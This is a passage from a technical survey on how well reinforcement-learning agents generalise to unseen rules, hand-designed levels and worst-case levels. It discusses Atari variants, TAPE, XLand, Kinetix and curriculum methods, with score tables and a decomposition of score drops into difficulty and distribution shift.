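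Unlike new seeds, which change the layout under the same rules, this test changes the rules and can keep the layout fixed. Formally, the context c now includes the rule, which is the part the agent cannot see.

### Finding out the rule during an episode

If the designers show the agent which rule applies, the test measures whether it can follow a rule it has never practised. If they don't, the agent has to work out the rule from the results of its actions, so the test measures adaptation within the episode as well as the transfer of old skills.

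In the toy game, an agent could find out which rule applies by walking to the exit first. If it doesn't earn the reward there, the old rule applies, so it fetches the key and comes back. On the level from seed 7, this takes 9 moves under the new rule and 21 under the old one, where the shortest solution is 15. To do this reliably, the agent needs memory, because the picture looks the same before and after a visit to a locked exit. Training under the old rule alone also gives the agent no reason to learn to check the exit first.

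Some rules make this kind of experiment too costly. Suppose that touching a locked exit ends the episode with no reward. Let k be the probability that the agent picks up the key before it touches the exit. Everything it sees up to that point is the same under both rules, so k is the same too. The agent can succeed under the old rule only if it takes the key first, and under the new rule only if it doesn't. Therefore

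R(π, old) ≤ k and R(π, new) ≤ 1 − k.

An agent that solves 98% of levels under the old rule can then solve at most 2% under the new one, however clever it is. A low score on unseen rules counts against an agent only if some agent with the same information could have done better.

### Atari games with altered rules

The simplest experiments train an agent under one set of rules and test it under another. Many Atari games have alternative modes and difficulty settings, which their designers added for human players. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) trained DQN agents on the default settings of four games for 50 million frames, then tested them on nine other settings. They also trained new agents on each of those settings for the same number of frames, which shows how well DQN can do there.

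| Game and change | Trained on the default game | Trained on the changed game |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway, some cars vary their speed | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| Freeway, buses and faster, heavier traffic | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Space Invaders, the shields move | 258.9 | 753.6 |
| Breakout, bricks stay hidden until hit | 43.4 | 67.6 |

In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road. Agents trained on the default game scored 31.4 on it, but only 15.8 on a version where some cars varied their speed. New agents trained on that version scored almost as much as the default agents did on the default game, so it is hardly more difficult, and the drop must come mostly from what the default agents had learned. In a version with buses, the default agents scored 0.2, while repeating one well-chosen action for the whole game earned 5.0. The agents' score on this version rose early in training and then fell as they specialised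 in the default game. Standard methods against overfitting raised their score on it to 5.8.

Some of these settings don't change the rules. The Breakout setting changes what the agent sees, and the settings in Hero, the fourth game, start the agent at later levels.

Researchers can also make their own variations. The games' source code is proprietary, but a program can change a game by overwriting the console's memory while it runs. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) revealed a shortcut in Pong. The computer opponent follows the ball up and down, so an agent can play well by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) tests for this shortcut by making the opponent stand still after returning the ball, so that its paddle no longer follows the ball.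 The table gives average scores for this and four other changes.

| Game and change | PPO, original game | PPO trained on original, changed game | PPO trained on changed game | People, original game | People, changed game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stops after its shot | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Boxing, agent has one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| Freeway, cars move in line | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
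| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 |

In the first three games, agents trained on the changed version did about as well as the original agents on the original version. The changed versions are therefore learnable, and the original agents failed because of what they had learned. The results for Kangaroo and Donkey Kong are less clear, because PPO scored 0 even when it trained on the changed version, although people found both games much easier without the hazards. In Kangaroo, agents normally earn points by punching monkeys, and without the monkeys an agent may never find a reward. A score of 0 in that game is weak evidence of a shortcut, although it shows that the agents had never learned to reach the end of the level. The human averages come from as few as three people per game.

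In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) report a larger human study. About 130 people each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and a changed version for 15 minutes each. On average, people did better on the changed version in 13 of the games. IMPALA, the most robust of six standard learning methods, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15. In Pong with the lazy opponent, the other five methods went from winning to losing heavily (DQN from 19 to −15), while IMPALA fell only from 9 to 6. In one version of Freeway with every car stopped, PPO fell from 31 to 8, but IMPALA rose from 33 to 35.

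Blüml and colleagues picked changes that hurt most agents and that they expected people to handle well, so the figure of 10 in 15 doesn't estimate how often a rule change defeats an agent. A few of the changes affect only colour. Some variations outside the human study helped agents. When the flying enemies in StarGunner stopped moving, DQN's score rose from about 59,000 to 235,000.

The agents in *HackAtari* saw only the last four frames, so they could not remember earlier evidence about a new rule. The original agents had trained under one set of rules, so they had never needed to. Their scores mainly measure how much of the old policy still works. To measure adaptation, researchers need agents that have trained under many rules.

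### TAPE

*TAPE* (Pan, 2026) uses a very small world in which only the rule changes. The world is a ring of 32 cells, each 0 or 1. At every step the agent flips one cell, and then all the cells update at once. A cell's new value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each pattern, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. These systems are known as elementary cellular automata. The agent has 32 steps to turn every cell to 0. It sees the cells and the time, but not the rule.

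Each training episode used a rule drawn at random from a training set, and the test used 30 rules that were not in this set. Pan trained seven kinds of standard agent, each with 20 random seeds, for 200,000 steps. Pan also tested a program that estimates which rule applies. It starts by giving every rule on a list of candidates the same probability, and after each step it shifts probability towards the rules that fit what happened. It then picks the action expected to bring the cells closest to the goal, with a bonus for actions that would reveal more about the rule. The table shows the share of episodes in which the agents reached the goal.

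| Agent | Training rules | Unseen rules |
|---|---|---|
| DQN trained on randomly altered observations | 0.082 | 0.056 |
| DQN | 0.073 | 0.048 |
| DQN with a learned summary of recent steps | 0.074 | 0.048 |
| PPO | 0.070 | 0.042 |
| DreamerV3-style agent, which learns a model of the world | 0.062 | 0.036 |
| Belief tracker | 0.273 | 0.202 |

Every agent does worse on unseen rules, and the scores are very low. Inferring the rule is probably not the main obstacle for a program that knows what form the rules take. One update from a random starting position shows the outcome for 32 patterns, which reveals all eight entries of the rule more than 80% of the time. Steering the cells to the goal is harder. A planner that knew the rule succeeded in only 18.7% of episodes, less than the belief tracker's 20.2% on unseen rules. The planner considered only 512 random sequences of eight actions at each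 step, so a more thorough search might score higher.

Pan cautions that 22 of the 30 test rules are chaotic, meaning they produce irregular patterns. This happened because Pan split the rules to get a varied test set, not a difficult one. In a small check with one episode per test rule, a planner with access to the rules succeeded on one of two stable rules, one of six periodic ones and none of the 22 chaotic ones. Part of the drop from 0.082 to 0.056 may therefore come from the test rules being harder rather than unfamiliar. The planner's score on the training rules alone would help separate these two effects, because the planner has access to every rule.

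The belief tracker's drop is ambiguous in the same way. Pan ran the tracker both with only the training rules as candidates and with all the rules, but reports a single pair of scores. If the candidates included the test rules, those rules were not new to the tracker either, so unfamiliarity cannot explain the drop.

The standard agents also struggled with rules they had trained on. Under rule 204, every cell keeps its value, so an agent only has to flip each 1 once. Pan trained two DQN variants on this rule alone, and their success rate was 0.00. Under rule 0, every cell becomes 0 whatever the agent does. An agent would get a success rate of 0.056 on 30 rules by solving one or two rules this easy and failing the rest. The main comparison doesn't include a random player to check this against.

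Pan's confidence intervals are narrow, for example 0.055 to 0.058 for the best standard agent on unseen rules, but they describe the variation between training runs. For estimating how the agent would do on other rules, the sample is the 30 rules, and Hoeffding's inequality would give an interval of about ±0.25 even if Pan had drawn them at random.

### Held-out games in XLand

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) held out goals instead of dynamics. Its environment, XLand, generates three-dimensional worlds with ramps, movable objects and up to three players, and the physics is the same in all of them. A game gives each player a goal made of simple conditions, such as "hold a purple sphere and be near a yellow sphere", sometimes with several alternatives. The agent receives its own goal as an input, so it doesn't have to infer it.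 It doesn't see its reward or the other players' goals.

The researchers generated a set of test games, then rejected any training game that matched one of them, even if the two matched only after swapping object colours. They combined the test games with unseen worlds and seven kinds of fellow player, which gave 11,746 test tasks. The final agent earned some reward in 95% of them, and in every task that a person could solve. This standard is lenient, since an agent only has to satisfy its goal for one of an episode's 900 time steps. On a stricter measure, the agent's median score was 112% of a reference value based on other trained agents, not on perfect play.

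Stooke and colleagues also wrote 42 tasks by hand, some of which the generator could not have produced. In one, a chasm separates the agent from its target, and a player that falls in cannot get out. No training world had such a trap, and the agents fell in. In another, a second player tries to stay near the agent, and the agent has to lead that player onto a particular floor. The agent could discover this only by experimenting with the other player's behaviour, and it did not experiment.

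On a selection of the hand-written tasks, the agent scored 39% of an upper limit on the possible reward. After another 100 million training steps on each task, which took about half an hour, it scored 77% and had learned to lead the second player. An agent trained from scratch with the same amount of training scored 9%. Earlier training on many goals had made new ones much quicker to learn, but the 77% is not a zero-shot result.

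### Hidden rules in XLand-MiniGrid

*XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) introduces a grid version of XLand in which both the dynamics and the goals vary. Under one rule, a blue pyramid and a purple square turn into a red circle when the agent puts them side by side. The goal might then be to place that red circle next to a green one. In the main experiments, the agent sees neither the rules nor the goal. Some rules are traps that use up an object the agent needs, so it can no longer solve the task in that attempt.

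The agent gets many attempts at each task. The objects start in new positions each time, but the rules and the goal stay the same, so an agent with a memory can experiment early and use what it learned later. A tester can compare the first attempt with later ones, which separates adaptation from transfer better than a single score does.

A program generates the rule sets by choosing a goal and working backwards to the objects the agent will need. Nikulin and colleagues provide four benchmarks, each with a million different rule sets, and software that splits them into training and test sets. The test rule sets are mostly new combinations of parts seen in training, so testing on them is much like the combinatorial interpolation described earlier.

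For a harder test, the researchers removed some types of goal, but no types of rule, from training and tested agents on 4,096 tasks with the missing goals. A large gap between training and test scores remained on all the benchmarks, even the least varied one. Part of the gap may be unavoidable, since an agent can recognise an unfamiliar hidden goal only after it happens to achieve it. But the agents were also far from perfect when no goals were held out. On the most varied benchmark, they were still well short of a perfect score after a trillion training steps.

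### In-distribution one level up

A program generated the test rule sets in XLand-MiniGrid, and the same program generated the training rule sets. The argument about unseen seeds therefore applies again, with rules in place of layouts. Let P be a distribution over rules, and for each rule z let p_z be the distribution of layouts. If researchers draw both the training rules and the test rules from P, the average test return estimates

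J_P(π) = E_{z∼P} E_{c∼p_z}[R(π, z, c)].

The test rules are new to the agent, but they come from the same distribution P as the training rules, so a score on them has the same limits as a score on unseen seeds. Holding out a whole rule generator doesn't remove this objection, because a critic can treat the generators as samples from a distribution over generators, and can repeat the argument at every higher level.

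This argument applies to the studies above to different degrees. It closely fits XLand's test games and the ordinary split in XLand-MiniGrid. It does not fit splits that remove whole types of goal, because the training generator can no longer produce those goals. TAPE is in between, since all its rules come from one list of 256 but Pan's main split was not random. Farebrother and colleagues accept the premise that an agent's tasks all come from one distribution, but argue that this is still a broader notion of generalization than the usual one.

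That is a good reply, because J_P covers more situations than the average return under any single rule, and testing it can expose differences between agents that no number of new layouts would. In the toy game, an agent that fetches the key first and one that tries the exit first get nearly the same score under the old rule. When the key locks the exit, the key-first agent fails on almost every level and the exit-first agent succeeds. The regress shows only that a claim about unseen rules must be stated relative to a rule distribution, just as a claim about unseen seeds must be stated relative to a generator.

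The number of training rule sets matters, much as the number of training seeds did. The Atari agents knew only one set of rules, so almost any change was a severe test for them. The ordinary split of a million rule sets is closer to protocol C and mostly rules out memorisation.

If the family of rules is small, testing every member ends the regress within that family. TAPE has only 256 rules, so a researcher could report the success rate under each one, leaving no rule of that form untested. For larger families, a guarantee that holds for every rule, like the one minimax regret training aims for, would have the same effect, though neither approach covers rules outside the family.

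The intended use often settles the question. Someone who needs an agent for three particular versions of a game can test it on those three, whether or not a more general distribution could have produced them.

Without a known use or a small family, a tester can take the rules from a source that the training generator cannot reproduce, such as games that outsiders write and keep secret. The argument then fails at its first step, because the researchers no longer pick the training and test rules in the same way. Atari's built-in modes come close to this, since their designers made them for human players and could not have tailored them to DQN. But Farebrother and colleagues tested only nine such settings, and nobody can say exactly what wider set of rules they represent.

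## Hand-designed test levels

Researchers can also make a test independent of the training generator without changing the rules, by using levels that people have designed.

A person who designs a level usually has a solution in mind and arranges the objects around it. In Car-Ramp, a level from *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman et al., 2024), a car must first drive away from its target to get a run-up, then jump a gap to reach it. A generator might produce a car, a ramp and a gap, but it would rarely give them the positions and sizes that make reversing the right first move. Similarly, the hand-drawn spiral in the toy game has an ordinary number of walls, but they form one long corridor.

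### Four arcade games

Justesen and colleagues studied the five human-designed levels in each of four games, then wrote level generators based on what they found. In Frogs, the agent crosses roads and rivers. In Zelda, it fights enemies and carries a key to a door. In Solarfox, it collects gems while dodging bullets, and in Boulderdash it also has to avoid falling boulders.

The researchers trained agents on generated levels and tested them on 30 generated levels of the highest difficulty and on the human levels. The table gives average scores for the better of two training methods in each game, with the highest possible score in brackets.

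| Game | Generated levels | Human levels | Random play, human levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frogs | 0.57 (1) | 0 (1) | 0 |
| Zelda | 4.51 (6.87) | 2.41 (8.40) | 0.09 |
| Solarfox | 32.43 (51.83) | 28.39 (46.00) | −2.51 |
| Boulderdash | 8.32 (29.80) | 6.97 (50.00) | 2.05 |

The drop in Frogs, mentioned earlier, is the most extreme. In Zelda, the agents' share of the possible score fell from 66% to 29%, and in Boulderdash it fell from 28% to 14%. In Solarfox it barely changed, from 63% to 62%, but that result comes from a single training run, while the others are averages over four.

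The Zelda agents trained on generated levels scored only 0.88 on the fifth human level. Agents trained only on the other four human levels scored 1.91, even though four levels are far too few to prevent memorisation. On the hardest generated levels, the order was reversed, with agents trained on generated levels scoring 4.51 and those trained on human levels scoring 2.37. One level is weak evidence, but it suggests that human levels share something that the generated levels lack.

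### A map of generated and human levels

Justesen and colleagues tried to see what the generators had missed. For each game, they generated 1,000 levels at the highest difficulty, added the human-designed levels, and encoded each level as a list of zeros and ones recording the tile type in each cell. They then used principal component analysis to reduce each list to two numbers, its positions along the two directions in which the lists vary most. Finally, they used the DBSCAN clustering algorithm to group levels that were close together on the resulting map and mark isolated ones as outliers.

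If distance on the map predicted failure, agents would do well on human-designed levels that fall inside a group of generated levels and badly on outliers. Solarfox fits this pattern. Its generated levels form three groups, depending on whether they contain green gems, blue gems or both, and the human-designed levels fall into two of them.

The other games fit less well. In Zelda, all the levels form a single group, yet the agents' share of the possible score fell by more than half. In Boulderdash, all five human levels are distant outliers, probably because they have a fixed amount of open space while the generated levels look more like caves. The proportional drop was about the same as in Zelda.

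Frogs is the hardest case to explain, because the agents never won any of its five human levels. The generated levels form 19 groups, and the most distant outlier is a human level with a river on the starting row, which the generator never produces. But the other four human levels lie near one of the groups, and Justesen and colleagues say the reason for the failures is not clear.

One possible reason is that the map emphasises whatever varies most between levels, which may not be what matters to an agent. Moving the toy game's exit to the left-hand edge would change only a couple of cells. The generator never varies which side the exit is on, so this feature would have almost no influence on the map's axes. An agent that searches for the exit only on the right would still fail. A whole row of water changes more cells, so it shows up on the map.

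### Random physics and 74 hand-made levels

Kinetix is a much broader environment. Its levels are 2D physics scenes made of circles, polygons, joints and thrusters, and some joints have motors. The agent controls every motor and thruster, and its goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching anything red. The generator builds a scene by adding one shape at a time, and rejects any scene that is solved when the agent does nothing. Many of the remaining scenes are impossible to solve.

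Matthews and colleagues also made 74 levels by hand. Some recreate standard control tasks, such as a walking robot and a moon lander, while others, such as a pinball table and a catapult, are new. The levels come in three sizes, based on how many parts a scene can contain.

The researchers trained separate agents on random levels of each size, for 5 billion steps each. They selected these levels with SFL, a method that *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) introduced. SFL runs the current policy on thousands of random levels and favours those the policy solves sometimes but not always. A level that the policy solves with probability p scores p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5 and zero for impossible levels.

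On small hand-made levels, the agent soon did better than random play and solved most levels without having trained on any of them. It solved a smaller share of the medium levels. On large levels, its solve rate rose slowly and sometimes fell, perhaps because large random scenes are more often impossible, so the agent learns less from them. Agents trained on large random levels without SFL's selection did worse than a random policy on the large hand-made levels.

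The agents' solve rate on 1,000 random levels of each size rose steadily throughout training. Their improvement on the hand-made levels was less regular, and their performance on one medium level that tests control of a thruster declined as training went on.

### What it means that a hand-made level is in the support

Matthews and colleagues say that the hand-made levels lie inside the support of the training distribution, although the agent never trains on them. They add that, in theory, one policy could be optimal on every level, because all levels share the same structure and the agent can see everything.

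Unfamiliar kinds of parts and hidden rules can't explain failures on the hand-made levels, which contain neither. Some of XLand's hand-written tasks, by contrast, contained things that its generator could not produce. Without hidden rules, an agent never has to fail one level to succeed on another, as it did when touching a locked exit ended the episode.

The remark does not make the test in-distribution, because that depends on how the researchers obtained the test levels. Readers also can't infer much from it about how well training prepares an agent for those levels. Positions and sizes in Kinetix vary continuously, so the probability of generating any exact level is zero. A level is in the support if the generator has a nonzero chance of producing levels arbitrarily close to it, but that chance can be tiny.

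Suppose a level like Car-Ramp works only if ten independent quantities, such as the height of the ramp and the width of the gap, each fall within a particular tenth of their range. A generator that draws each quantity uniformly would produce such a level about once in ten billion levels. Kinetix agents train on tens of millions of random levels, so their training would probably never include one.

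Because the hand-made levels are in the generator's support, a better choice of training levels can help the agent solve them. SFL used the same generator as plain random sampling and led to higher solve rates on hand-made levels of every size. Selecting levels this way could not prepare the toy agent for blue keys, because its generator never produces them.

Training on random levels can also help with a level that the agent still mostly fails. An agent trained only on Car-Ramp for a billion steps never reached the target. The agent trained on random levels reached it in about 5% of attempts, and became reliable after a little further training on Car-Ramp. Matthews and colleagues stress that they saw this on only 2 of the 74 levels.

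Human design can also make a task easier. In another experiment, the researchers put a target out of reach at the top of the scene and measured whether the agent could steer a body to a position underneath it. The agent did this very well with a hand-designed car and a hand-designed body with a thruster, and slightly less well with a snake. It did worse with 2,000 randomly generated bodies than with any of these three. Random generation doesn't filter out bodies that are hard to steer, which people seldom design.

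### Mazes for testing curriculum methods

SFL is a curriculum method, meaning it chooses training levels to suit the agent's progress. Researchers usually test such methods on hand-designed mazes, a practice that goes back to *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020).

PAIRED trains three networks together. One builds a maze by placing the agent, the goal and the walls. The other two are agents that attempt the maze, and the builder's reward is the second agent's score minus the first's. This reward is highest for mazes that the second agent can solve and the first cannot, and it is zero for impossible mazes because both agents fail. The first agent is the one researchers later test.

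Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with domain randomization, which places everything at random, and with a "minimax" builder that simply tries to make the agent fail. Each agent sees only the area around it. All three methods did well on two tests with numbers of blocks outside the training range, although the minimax agents did significantly worse with 50 blocks. Two mazes designed by a person were much harder:

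| Maze | PAIRED | Minimax | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% | 0% | 0% |

Unusual arrangements of blocks were therefore harder for the agents than block counts above those seen in training. Dennis and colleagues attribute PAIRED's advantage to the complexity of the mazes its builder produced. Those mazes looked similar to the hand-designed ones within an agent's small field of view.

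They also tested a simple layout of four rooms. They call it within-distribution, meaning that random sampling could produce it, but is unlikely to.

Later methods do much better on these mazes. Besides the 1,000 random layouts described earlier, Liu and Chen used ten hand-designed mazes, four of which are in the table. PLR replays random levels on which the agent's estimated regret is high. PATH, Liu and Chen's own method, adds blocks to a layout as the agent masters each version.

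| Test | Domain randomization | PLR | ACCEL | PATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random layouts | 95.0% | 97.7% | 97.6% | 99.4% |
| Ten hand-designed mazes, average | 66% | 79% | 84% | 98% |
| Labyrinth | 60% | 100% | 58% | 100% |
| Maze | 33% | 60% | 79% | 100% |
| SixteenRooms | 84% | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| SixteenRoomsFewerDoors | 42% | 61% | 28% | 87% |

The methods are within 5 points of each other on the random layouts and 32 points apart on the hand-designed mazes. Liu and Chen had the agents always take their most probable action on the random layouts but sample their actions on the mazes, which may explain part of each method's drop. This difference does not affect the comparison between methods within each row.

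The last two rows come closest to a controlled comparison. Removing some of the doors between the sixteen rooms cut ACCEL's solve rate from 98% to 28%, below that of domain randomization.

The difficulty of a hand-designed test also depends on the training generator. The usual training mazes have between 0 and 60 blocks. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) also trained agents on mazes with a strict limit of 25 blocks, which made the same test mazes harder for them.

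Some hand-designed sets are too hard to be informative. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) reports results for four training methods on hand-designed problems that pair a layout with a task. All four methods had a solve rate of 0 on several of these problems, including one with a spiral layout, so those problems cannot be used to rank the methods. On another maze, one method succeeded in 36% of attempts, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0% to 72%.

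### Terrain with one obstacle at a time

For a simulated two-legged walker, designers can set terrain parameters instead of drawing levels. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), which introduced ACCEL, tested walkers on four terrains, each with a single challenge: stumps, pits, stairs or rough ground. The training terrains contained all four challenges to varying degrees.

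Liu and Chen used the same four tests. They set pit width to 5, where training allows up to 10, and stump height to 2, where training allows up to 5. Every setting is therefore within the range that training could reach, but the tests are unusual because the other obstacles are missing. PATH's average return on the pits was 230, which is Liu and Chen's threshold for counting a terrain as solved. The other three methods scored between 22 and 39. On stumps, PATH scored 239 and ACCEL 93.

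Unlike the random mazes, the random terrains were harder than the hand-designed ones. PATH solved only 11% of the random terrains. A uniform draw from the whole parameter space often combines several large obstacles, while the designers chose moderate ones. A score on hand-designed levels therefore depends on how hard the designers made them as well as on how unfamiliar they are.

### The objection that such sets are arbitrary

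Rutherford and colleagues object that hand-designed levels are arbitrary, so performance on them does not represent performance in general. They accept that such levels show how agents do on tasks relevant to people.

In Liu and Chen's results, ACCEL averages 84% over all ten mazes and PLR 79%. Without Labyrinth2 and Maze2, PLR averages 85% and ACCEL 80%, so the ranking depends on the choice of mazes. The ten mazes are not a random sample of all the mazes people might design, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to an agent's average success on that wider set. Even if they were, the inequality would give an interval of about ±43 percentage points.

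The objection is weaker when people made the test scenes for purposes other than testing. *ProcTHOR* (Deitke, VanderBilt et al., 2022) trained simulated household robots in 10,000 generated houses. Without further training, the robots did well on benchmarks with hand-built rooms or scans of real buildings, often beating earlier systems trained on those benchmarks. *MetaDrive* (Li, Peng et al., 2021), a driving simulator, joins pieces of road at random and can also import real road scenes. In its experiments, larger and more varied training sets improved driving on unseen scenes. Real roads and buildings may still be a biased sample, but they come from a population that people care about for reasons other than testing.

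### Scoring an agent on its worst levels

Rutherford and colleagues also object that hand-designed sets don't test the main claim of many curriculum methods, which is that the methods make agents robust to the worst solvable levels. They propose the following test instead.

1. Sample 10,000 random levels and keep only solvable ones in the set.
2. Run the agent for 10 episodes on each level.
3. Find the α% of levels on which it succeeded least often.
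4. Run it again on those levels and report its average success.

The result is an estimate of the conditional value at risk (CVaR). Unlike an average, it distinguishes an agent with a small risk of failure on every level from one that always fails on a few levels.

The second run matters because some levels look bad by chance. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, give an example in which the agent has a 50% chance of success on each of 2,000 levels. With four episodes per level, about 6% of levels show no successes and 25% show exactly one. The worst quarter then appears to have a success rate of 19%, although every level is equally hard. New episodes on the selected levels would give a rate of about 50%. When levels do differ in difficulty, the second run tends to slightly overestimate the success rate on the worst quarter, because the selected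 levels are not exactly the worst ones.

Rutherford and colleagues used this test on a simulated robot that finds its way around obstacles with a laser scanner. Every method performed about equally well on the ordinary average over all levels (α = 100%), but SFL was clearly better than ACCEL, PLR and domain randomization on the worst levels, over a wide range of α. In MiniGrid mazes, most methods did about equally well on the hand-designed test set, but SFL was again significantly better on the worst sampled levels.

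### How far the worst levels reach

The worst-level score has a precise connection to distribution shift. Write α as a fraction, let p be the distribution that supplied the sampled levels, and ignore sampling error. Then

CVaR_α(π) = min J_q(π), taken over every distribution q with q(c) ≤ p(c)/α for all levels c.

To see why, suppose someone wants to lower the agent's average by changing the probabilities of levels, but can multiply each one by at most 1/α. The average falls most if they multiply the probabilities of the worst levels by 1/α, starting with the very worst, until these add up to 1, and set the rest to zero. The new distribution then consists of exactly the worst share α of the old one.

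This is the earlier assumption q(c) ≤ M·p(c), with M = 1/α. The agent's average success on its worst 1% of levels is therefore a lower bound on its average success under any distribution that makes no level more than 100 times as likely as before. For the toy generator with w restricted to between 0 and 0.15, M was 2, so the agent's average success on its worst half of the original levels is a lower bound on its average success on the restricted levels.

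The tail in this formula still consists of the generator's own levels, so the score leaves out levels the generator can't produce. In CoinRun, the coin is at the far right in every level, including the worst 1%. The score also leaves out levels that the generator can produce but almost never does, such as the toy game's long winding corridors.

People also choose the generator, and that choice can be as arbitrary as a choice of mazes. Lowering the limit on blocks from 60 to 25 would change which levels make up the worst 1%, and might change which method does best on them. But once the generator is fixed, the worst-level score doesn't require anyone to choose individual test levels.

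Gilewicz and colleagues' experiments compare random levels, the tail of those levels, and structured terrain. They trained simulated four-legged robots with fourteen curriculum methods and five robot designs, with five training runs for each combination of method and design. Random terrains mix slopes, stairs, bumps, gaps and blocks. The structured test set, which none of the methods trained on, has seven families of terrain, such as stairs, trenches and waves. People chose the families, and a program made 64 versions of each at four strengths, so the results don't depend on a few individual levels.

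For the robot called Barkour, three of the methods had these success rates:

| Method | Random terrain | Structured terrain |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain curriculum | 60.1% | 42.8% |
| ACCEL with a learning-progress score | 59.0% | 30.1% |
| A version of SFL | 31.1% | 45.2% |

The terrain curriculum makes the ground harder when the robot succeeds and easier when it travels too little. This curriculum and the ACCEL variant are practically tied on random terrain but differ by almost 13 points on structured terrain. The version of SFL scores far below both on random terrain but has the best average of all fourteen methods on structured terrain. Its lead over the terrain curriculum there is not statistically significant.

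SFL would not have stood out on the hardest random levels either. On the hardest quarter of Barkour's random terrains, the only methods not significantly below the best were ones already in the leading group on the full average, and SFL was not among them. Its low score may be partly because it trained on full-strength terrain, while these terrains had only a quarter of that strength. But on full-strength random terrain, the terrain curriculum was the only method in the leading group, although no method solved more than 5% of those levels.

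## Whether scores on unseen seeds predict scores under a shift

Scores on unseen seeds could still be a good proxy for performance under other conditions if agents that do better on unseen seeds also tend to do better under those conditions. With the four-legged robots, though, a method that scored far below the leaders on random terrain had the best average on structured terrain. To find out how often the proxy fails, we need studies that report both kinds of score, and we need to interpret any drop between them carefully.

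### Difficulty and the cost of the shift

A policy may score lower on q because the levels are unfamiliar or because they are harder. Let π_p be an agent trained on p, and let π_q be a reference agent trained in the same way on q. Then

J_p(π_p) − J_q(π_p) = [J_p(π_p) − J_q(π_q)] + [J_q(π_q) − J_q(π_p)].

This always holds because the two J_q(π_q) terms cancel. The first bracket compares two agents, each tested on the distribution it trained on, so it measures how much harder q is than p. The second compares two agents on the same test levels, so it measures how much score is lost by training on p instead of q.

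Suppose an agent scores 0.90 on p and 0.60 on q, and the reference agent scores 0.70 on q. The agent's score drops by 0.30, of which 0.20 is due to q being harder and 0.10 to the shift.

The Atari experiments described earlier included such reference agents. When some cars in Freeway varied their speed, the DQN agents' score fell by 15.6 points, of which 1.5 were due to difficulty and 14.1 to the shift itself. In the version with buses, the score fell by 31.2 points, with 26.6 due to difficulty and 4.6 to the shift. But these figures measure difficulty only for DQN with a fixed amount of training. With buses, even the reference agents did slightly worse than an agent that repeats one well-chosen action, so that version might well be easier for a better learning method.

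A shift between training and test levels can even improve performance. In Kinetix, training on random levels prepared agents for the Car-Ramp level better than training on Car-Ramp itself.

Harder test cases also explain part of the drop in image classification accuracy under a shift. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) gives each test image a confusion score based on the probabilities that a model assigns to the classes. Models make more errors on images with high scores, and out-of-distribution test sets contain more of these images, which the paper calls a major source of the drop. However, the score depends on what the model learned in training, so an image may score high because it is unfamiliar rather than inherently hard. A reference agent separates these two causes more cleanly.

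### When nobody can train a reference agent

Some test sets are so small that agents trained on them memorise the levels. In the study by Justesen and colleagues, agents trained on four human-designed Zelda levels had largely memorised them, and scored between 7.0 and 8.2 on those same levels, out of a maximum of 8 or 10. If we used those scores for J_q(π_q), the human-designed levels would look easy, and we would attribute nearly the whole drop to the shift.

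One substitute is a planner that knows the rules, but a tester needs the planner's scores on both p and q. In TAPE, combining the planner's score on q with a trained agent's score on p would give a negative difficulty because the planner is a stronger player.

A planner can also fail where a trained agent succeeds. Pan ran a smaller version of TAPE with 16 cells and 16 steps. On two chaotic rules, a planner that knew the rule succeeded in 10% and 5% of episodes. A DQN variant with a learned summary of recent steps, trained on each rule separately, succeeded in 95% and 94%. The planner's failure on all 22 chaotic test rules in the full-sized version is therefore weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems.

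Human scores have a different problem: people bring knowledge the agents lack and may also find q unfamiliar. In Obstacle Tower, the new visual theme lowered human scores by 6.3 floors and Rainbow's by 2.6, so the agent coped better than people by subtraction but worse by proportion. If Rainbow had kept 60% of its 3.4 floors, as people did of theirs, it would have solved about 2.0, which would attribute about 1.4 floors of its drop to difficulty and 1.2 to the shift. The data don't show whether subtraction or proportion is the right calculation.

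People and agents can even disagree about which version is harder, as they did about Donkey Kong without barrels.

Random play is easy to measure and gives a lower reference score for both distributions. Keshari notes that researchers have long rescaled Atari scores so that random play is 0 and a human score is 1. To compare two versions of a game on this scale, a tester has to measure both reference scores again on the changed version.

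### Rankings in reinforcement learning

When choosing between agents, the size of the drop in scores matters less than whether the agents' ranking stays the same. If every agent loses 0.30, the best one on unseen seeds is still the best after the shift.

TAPE is the clearest example, because its seven standard agents rank in almost the same order on unseen rules as on training rules. Of the 21 pairs of agents, 19 keep their order and two become ties. The correlation between the two sets of success rates is 0.98. But all the scores are so low that the ranking may reflect little more than how reliably each agent solves a few easy rules. Four of the seven agents are variants of DQN, and those four take the top four places on both sets of rules.

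Pan also reports how far the cells were from the goal at the end of an episode. For all seven agents, this distance equals one minus the success rate, so it adds no information about the ranking, even among agents that rarely succeed.

Justesen and colleagues compared training on generated levels at maximum difficulty with training on generated levels that got harder as the agent won. The table gives average scores on the hardest generated levels and on the five human-designed ones.

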